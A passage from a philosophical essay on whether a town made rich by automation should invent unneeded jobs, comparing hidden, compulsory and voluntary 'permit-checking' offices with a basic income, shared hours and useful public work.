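Artificial jobs could therefore help people through the transition to a society without work, and Korinek and Juelfs accept state support for jobs during it. But the jobs could also delay the transition, because children who watch their parents leave for the office learn that adults ought to have jobs. The town could reduce this risk by closing the offices to new entrants. If it admitted only people who were already 30, and they retired at 65, the offices would be empty after 35 years. Younger people would have to manage without these jobs,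 but they would have had less time to come to depend on one.

The simplest argument for inventing jobs is that people want them, and a democratic government should normally give people what they want. Cholbi (2018) argues in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* that governments should give this desire less weight. An adaptive preference is one people form when unjust conditions limit their options, so that the alternatives come to seem unthinkable. Women in a society that keeps them out of universities may not want to attend one, but the universities should still admit them. Cholbi thinks people similarly want jobs because they have had to work to live and everyone around them treats work as essential. Skidelsky (2019) also observes in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves* that people dread the end of work because earning a living has been their main occupation throughout history.

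Cholbi's argument for discounting the desire for work also applies to the desire for leisure, because both come from the same conditions. Someone with a bad boss and a long commute may imagine that idleness is better than it is. If the council discounts both desires, it has little left on which to base a decision. The council would also be paternalistic if it overruled residents on the grounds that they do not know what they really want, whether they want work or leisure.

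A more useful distinction is between wanting a job for oneself and wanting one's neighbours to have jobs. If a resident wants to check permits, the council has a reason to provide a desk, but a resident's belief that the neighbours would not cope without jobs does not give it a reason to make them work.

### What people would lose

A forty-hour job with six weeks' holiday takes up nearly a third of a person's waking hours in a year. Livingston would rather give everyone an income regardless of what they produce, and thinks that love, in the broad sense of looking after one another, can replace work. Livingston disagrees with writers who accept a guaranteed income but want people to use their free time for something important, and asks why people shouldn't waste the rest of their time if time at work has become worthless.

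If invented work wastes people's time, it must be because somebody else decides how they spend it. The objection can't be that the work produces nothing, because a permit-checker in an invented job would produce no more by watching television. An hour that people choose to spend checking permits is no more wasted than an hour of golf.

The political theorist Kathi Weeks argues in *The Problem with Work* (2011) that campaigns for more or better jobs leave the work ethic unchallenged. She wants a basic income and shorter hours, partly because people need free time to find out how else they might live. If she is right, spending forty hours a week in an office would keep people from trying out ways of living that could make the office unnecessary. But free time does not guarantee that people will experiment. The unemployed of Marienthal had plenty of it and became less active, though they were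 also poor and had not chosen their situation.

### Hidden, compulsory or voluntary

Whether artificial jobs treat people badly depends on whether they know nobody needs the work and whether they can refuse it. The council could run the offices in three ways.

The council could conceal that a program has already checked the permits. This might preserve workers' feeling of contributing, which they would probably lose if they knew the truth. But they would then make real sacrifices for a false reason. A permit-checker might miss a daughter's school play to finish an urgent batch, when they would have gone had they known that nobody was waiting for the permits. The deception also makes the waste worse, because it prevents workers from judging whether the job is worth their time.

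The council might ask for consent in advance, as doctors do in a trial where some patients receive a dummy pill. It could announce that one job in ten is unneeded, without saying which ones. Residents who accepted a job on those terms would have less reason to complain of deception, but every worker would wonder whether their own job was needed.

**Open but compulsory.** The council could admit that the work is unneeded and still make people's income depend on attending. *Getting People into Work*, a working paper on welfare reform, lists four arguments for making benefit claimants take part in work programmes: efficiency, sustainability, paternalism and justice. Most of them fail in the town. Compulsory work that produces nothing cannot make the economy more efficient, and the welfare system does not need more workers if machines produce enough to fund it. Justice might require people to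 give something back for what they receive, but checking a permit that has already been checked benefits nobody. Arneson (1990), in *Is Work Special?*, defends guaranteed jobs over cash partly because they keep out "nonneedy bohemians", people who would take the cash without needing it. The town can afford an income for everyone, so it has no reason to keep anyone out.

The only remaining argument is paternalistic, that the work is good for the people who have to do it. Paternalism is sometimes reasonable. Most people accept seat belt laws, which take a driver a few seconds to obey and protect almost everyone in the same way. But a compulsory job takes up a third of waking life, and its benefits vary greatly from person to person. The evidence on retirement and on mothers at home also suggests that having a choice matters more than having a job, so compulsion could remove much of the benefit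 meant to justify it.

It would also be degrading. Nineteenth-century British prisons punished inmates by making them turn a crank that drove nothing. The town's offices would be far more comfortable, but they would also make people do useless work because someone else had decided it would improve them. The Point quotes the French philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote that humanity had collectively freed itself from nature and then taken over nature's role of oppressing the individual. Compulsory offices would be an exact example, because the council would be reimposing a need to work that machines had removed.

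**Open and voluntary.** The council could pay everyone an adequate income, tell them the truth about the permits and offer a desk to anyone who wanted one. Crooked Timber's *GMI + JG = paid work as a choice for all* (2018) proposes a similar combination of a guaranteed minimum income and a job guarantee, but does not suggest that the jobs should be useless. One reader asked why anyone would work if the income already provided a decent living. Others replied that people want more than a decent living and that some paid work is a better way to spend time. In a town of plenty, fewer people would come for the money, so most of those who came would probably like the work.

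This version deceives nobody and forces nobody, and its workers do not waste their own time. But residents who never use the offices could fairly ask why the council pays for desks and supervisors but not for their choir.

Susskind connects this complaint to the liberal principle that the state should be neutral between different ideas of a good life. Strong neutrality requires policies to help every way of life equally, which no government manages. Weak neutrality requires only that the government not adopt a policy because it prefers one way of life. Offices that exist because work is good for people break even the weak principle. Susskind argues that a government cannot stay neutral by doing nothing, since paying people a basic income instead of creating jobs favours leisure, family or politics over work.

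That seems true of a basic income's effects but not necessarily of the reasons for it, because people can spend the money on whatever they value, including a rented desk. The town could go further and offer every resident the yearly cost of a desk to spend on any organised activity, so the permit office would have to compete with the choir and the football club.

Social pressure is harder to remove. If most residents took an office job, their neighbours might think less of those who refused, and the jobs would then not be truly voluntary. The town could protect people who refused by giving the jobs no special status, but that would also remove some of the standing that made the jobs attractive. Even if the council ran the voluntary offices well, the people in them would still be contributing nothing.

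### Do people have a claim to contribute?

In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2024) ask what would be unjust about a society in which machines did most paid and unpaid work. Productive justice concerns the fair distribution of work's benefits and burdens. They consider five benefits of work: income, excellence, community, meaningfulness and social contribution. People could get the first four elsewhere if they had a secure income, and they get them from jobs now mainly because jobs take up so much of their time. Social contribution is different because Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define work as activity that meets other people's needs. By that definition, checking a permit that a program has already checked is not work, even if someone is paid to do it.

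They do not think games could fill the gap. A round of golf may cheer up a depressed friend, but society does not depend on golf as it depends on people bringing up children. Building a house for fun would not count either, since anyone who needed a house would have robots build it.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns nevertheless doubt that the loss would be unjust. Theories that value contribution usually do so because people depend on one another and citizens gain self-respect from doing their share. If machines ended most of that dependence, it would be odd to keep judging people by how much they contribute. Some philosophers reply that a society where robots do nearly everything would no longer be a human society, but Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think this assumes what it needs to prove.

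Desmond, by contrast, defends a right to contribute. A right puts duties on other people, so Desmond thinks it has to pass two tests. It must be effective, meaning that carrying out the duties serves the interest behind the right. People have an interest in romantic love, for example, but a right to it would defeat itself, because they want a lover who is not acting out of duty. A right must also be efficient, meaning that no right with less burdensome duties would serve the interest as well. People need drinking water, but they have no right to water from a glacier if a well would do.

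Desmond argues that a right to a paid job fails the second test, because people gain esteem, skill and company from contributing to others, and paying them adds to the cost but not to these benefits. They would do better with opportunities to contribute unpaid, and the money saved could go towards a basic income. This seems right for a society where people already respect volunteers, but less convincing where people take a wage as proof that somebody values the work, as the Marienthal participants seemed to when they preferred paid orders.

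On Desmond's account, artificial jobs could not satisfy such a right, because labour counts as a contribution only if it serves someone else's interests. Scrapping the software would make permit-checking useful again, but it would leave the whole town worse off. Unless people had no other way to be useful, the right would not entitle them to that particular work, just as a right to water does not entitle anyone to water from a glacier.

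Much of the disagreement goes away if the claim to contribute is really two claims. One is a claim to be useful to society at large, and Althorpe and Finneron-Burns are probably right that it weakens as society needs less from people. Pensioners are already full citizens without producing anything. The other rests on a need to matter to particular people, which the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, whom Desmond discusses, calls the "need to be needed" and considers a basic human need. Machines that make shoes and check permits do not threaten that need, and the friend at the golf club helps to meet it. An artificial job satisfies neither claim, and it takes up time its holder could have spent being useful to somebody.

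### Sharing the care that remains

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect people to still be needed after automation for what they call affective care, which includes sympathy, attention and love. Robots may be able to feed, wash and move people, but they cannot provide this kind of care. The forecast could fail if machines come to imitate it well enough that some people stop minding the difference. If the forecast holds, the town will be paying people to check permits while there is still necessary work to do.

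Free time alone would probably not divide care work fairly. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns cite figures showing that in families where the mother earns the income and the father stays at home, fathers spent 19 hours a week on childcare and mothers 21. Women might therefore go on caring for others while men enjoyed the leisure. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest that everyone could have to do a share of care, as in proposals for a "Care Corps" or civilian service.

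This compulsion has a better justification than compulsory permit-checking. The council would make people work because others need their help and because it is unfair to leave the job to someone else, so it would not have to claim that the work was good for them. But affective care is a bad thing to conscript people for. A lonely old man wants a visitor who cares about him, and one who came only to complete a quota might make him feel worse. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns acknowledge that some conscripts would be uninterested or bad at caring. The town could instead require people to share the practical tasks around care, and make it easy for them to form friendships while they do so.

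### Three alternatives

The town could pay an unconditional income and help residents run projects of their own, from visiting schemes to football leagues. Korinek and Juelfs prefer an unconditional income, and *The Right to Work and Basic Income Guarantees* (Harvey, 2005) reports that supporters of such an income see it as a fairer way to let everyone pursue work they find rewarding. This approach wastes little and forces nobody to take part. Its main weakness is that people who struggle to organise their own lives may join nothing, so the town would need to pay good organisers. It also gives people no automatic social standing, which some would miss badly at first.

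Residents could also share out whatever necessary work remained. If 20,000 adults had 200,000 hours of it a week, each would do ten hours. Everyone would contribute something real, and nobody would be the only person without a job. Skilled work is harder to share. If a surgeon needs 10,000 hours of training and then works for forty years, with six weeks off a year, training takes up about 12% of their combined training and working hours at forty hours a week, and about 35% at ten. Patients might also prefer a surgeon who operates more often. A limit on hours would also restrict people who love their jobs. And if machines cut the necessary work to 20,000 hours a week, each resident would have only one hour, too little to build a way of life around.

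Finally, the council could pay people to do useful things that machines could do more cheaply, such as looking after parks or teaching swimming. Scott Ferguson, in a reply to Livingston published by the Stanford Humanities Center, argues that employment is always a political decision and that governments can always afford to support meaningful work. The town can afford it, but if machines would otherwise have done the job, a gardener knows that the park would have been just as tidy anyway.

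Such work can also leave the people it serves worse off. Some patients would want a robot to nurse them, especially if it made fewer mistakes, though Noonan expects us not to want this. The council should therefore let patients choose, and if they choose the human nurse, the job is no longer artificial.

| Arrangement | Waste | Paternalism | Deception | Real contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden artificial jobs | High | High | Yes | None, though workers believe in it |
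| Open, compulsory artificial jobs | High | High | No | None |
| Open, voluntary artificial jobs | Some public money | Slight, if the council favours offices over other activities | No | None |
| Unconditional income with voluntary projects | Low | Little | No | Yes, if a project meets a need |
| Shorter hours for everyone | Extra training | Some, for people who want longer hours | No | Yes, while necessary work lasts |
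| Useful public work that machines could do | Some, because machines are cheaper | Little, if the people it serves can choose a machine | No | Partial, because the worker is replaceable |

Shorter hours look best while there is enough necessary work to share, and they could be combined with an unconditional income that grew as that work ran out. Residents would then lose their jobs a few hours at a time, and would have evenings and long weekends to find out what else they liked. The voluntary permit office could stay open for people who still wanted it, on the same terms as the choir. There would be no reason to keep the hidden or compulsory offices, because the people who benefited from them could benefit nearly as much from an office they were free to leave.
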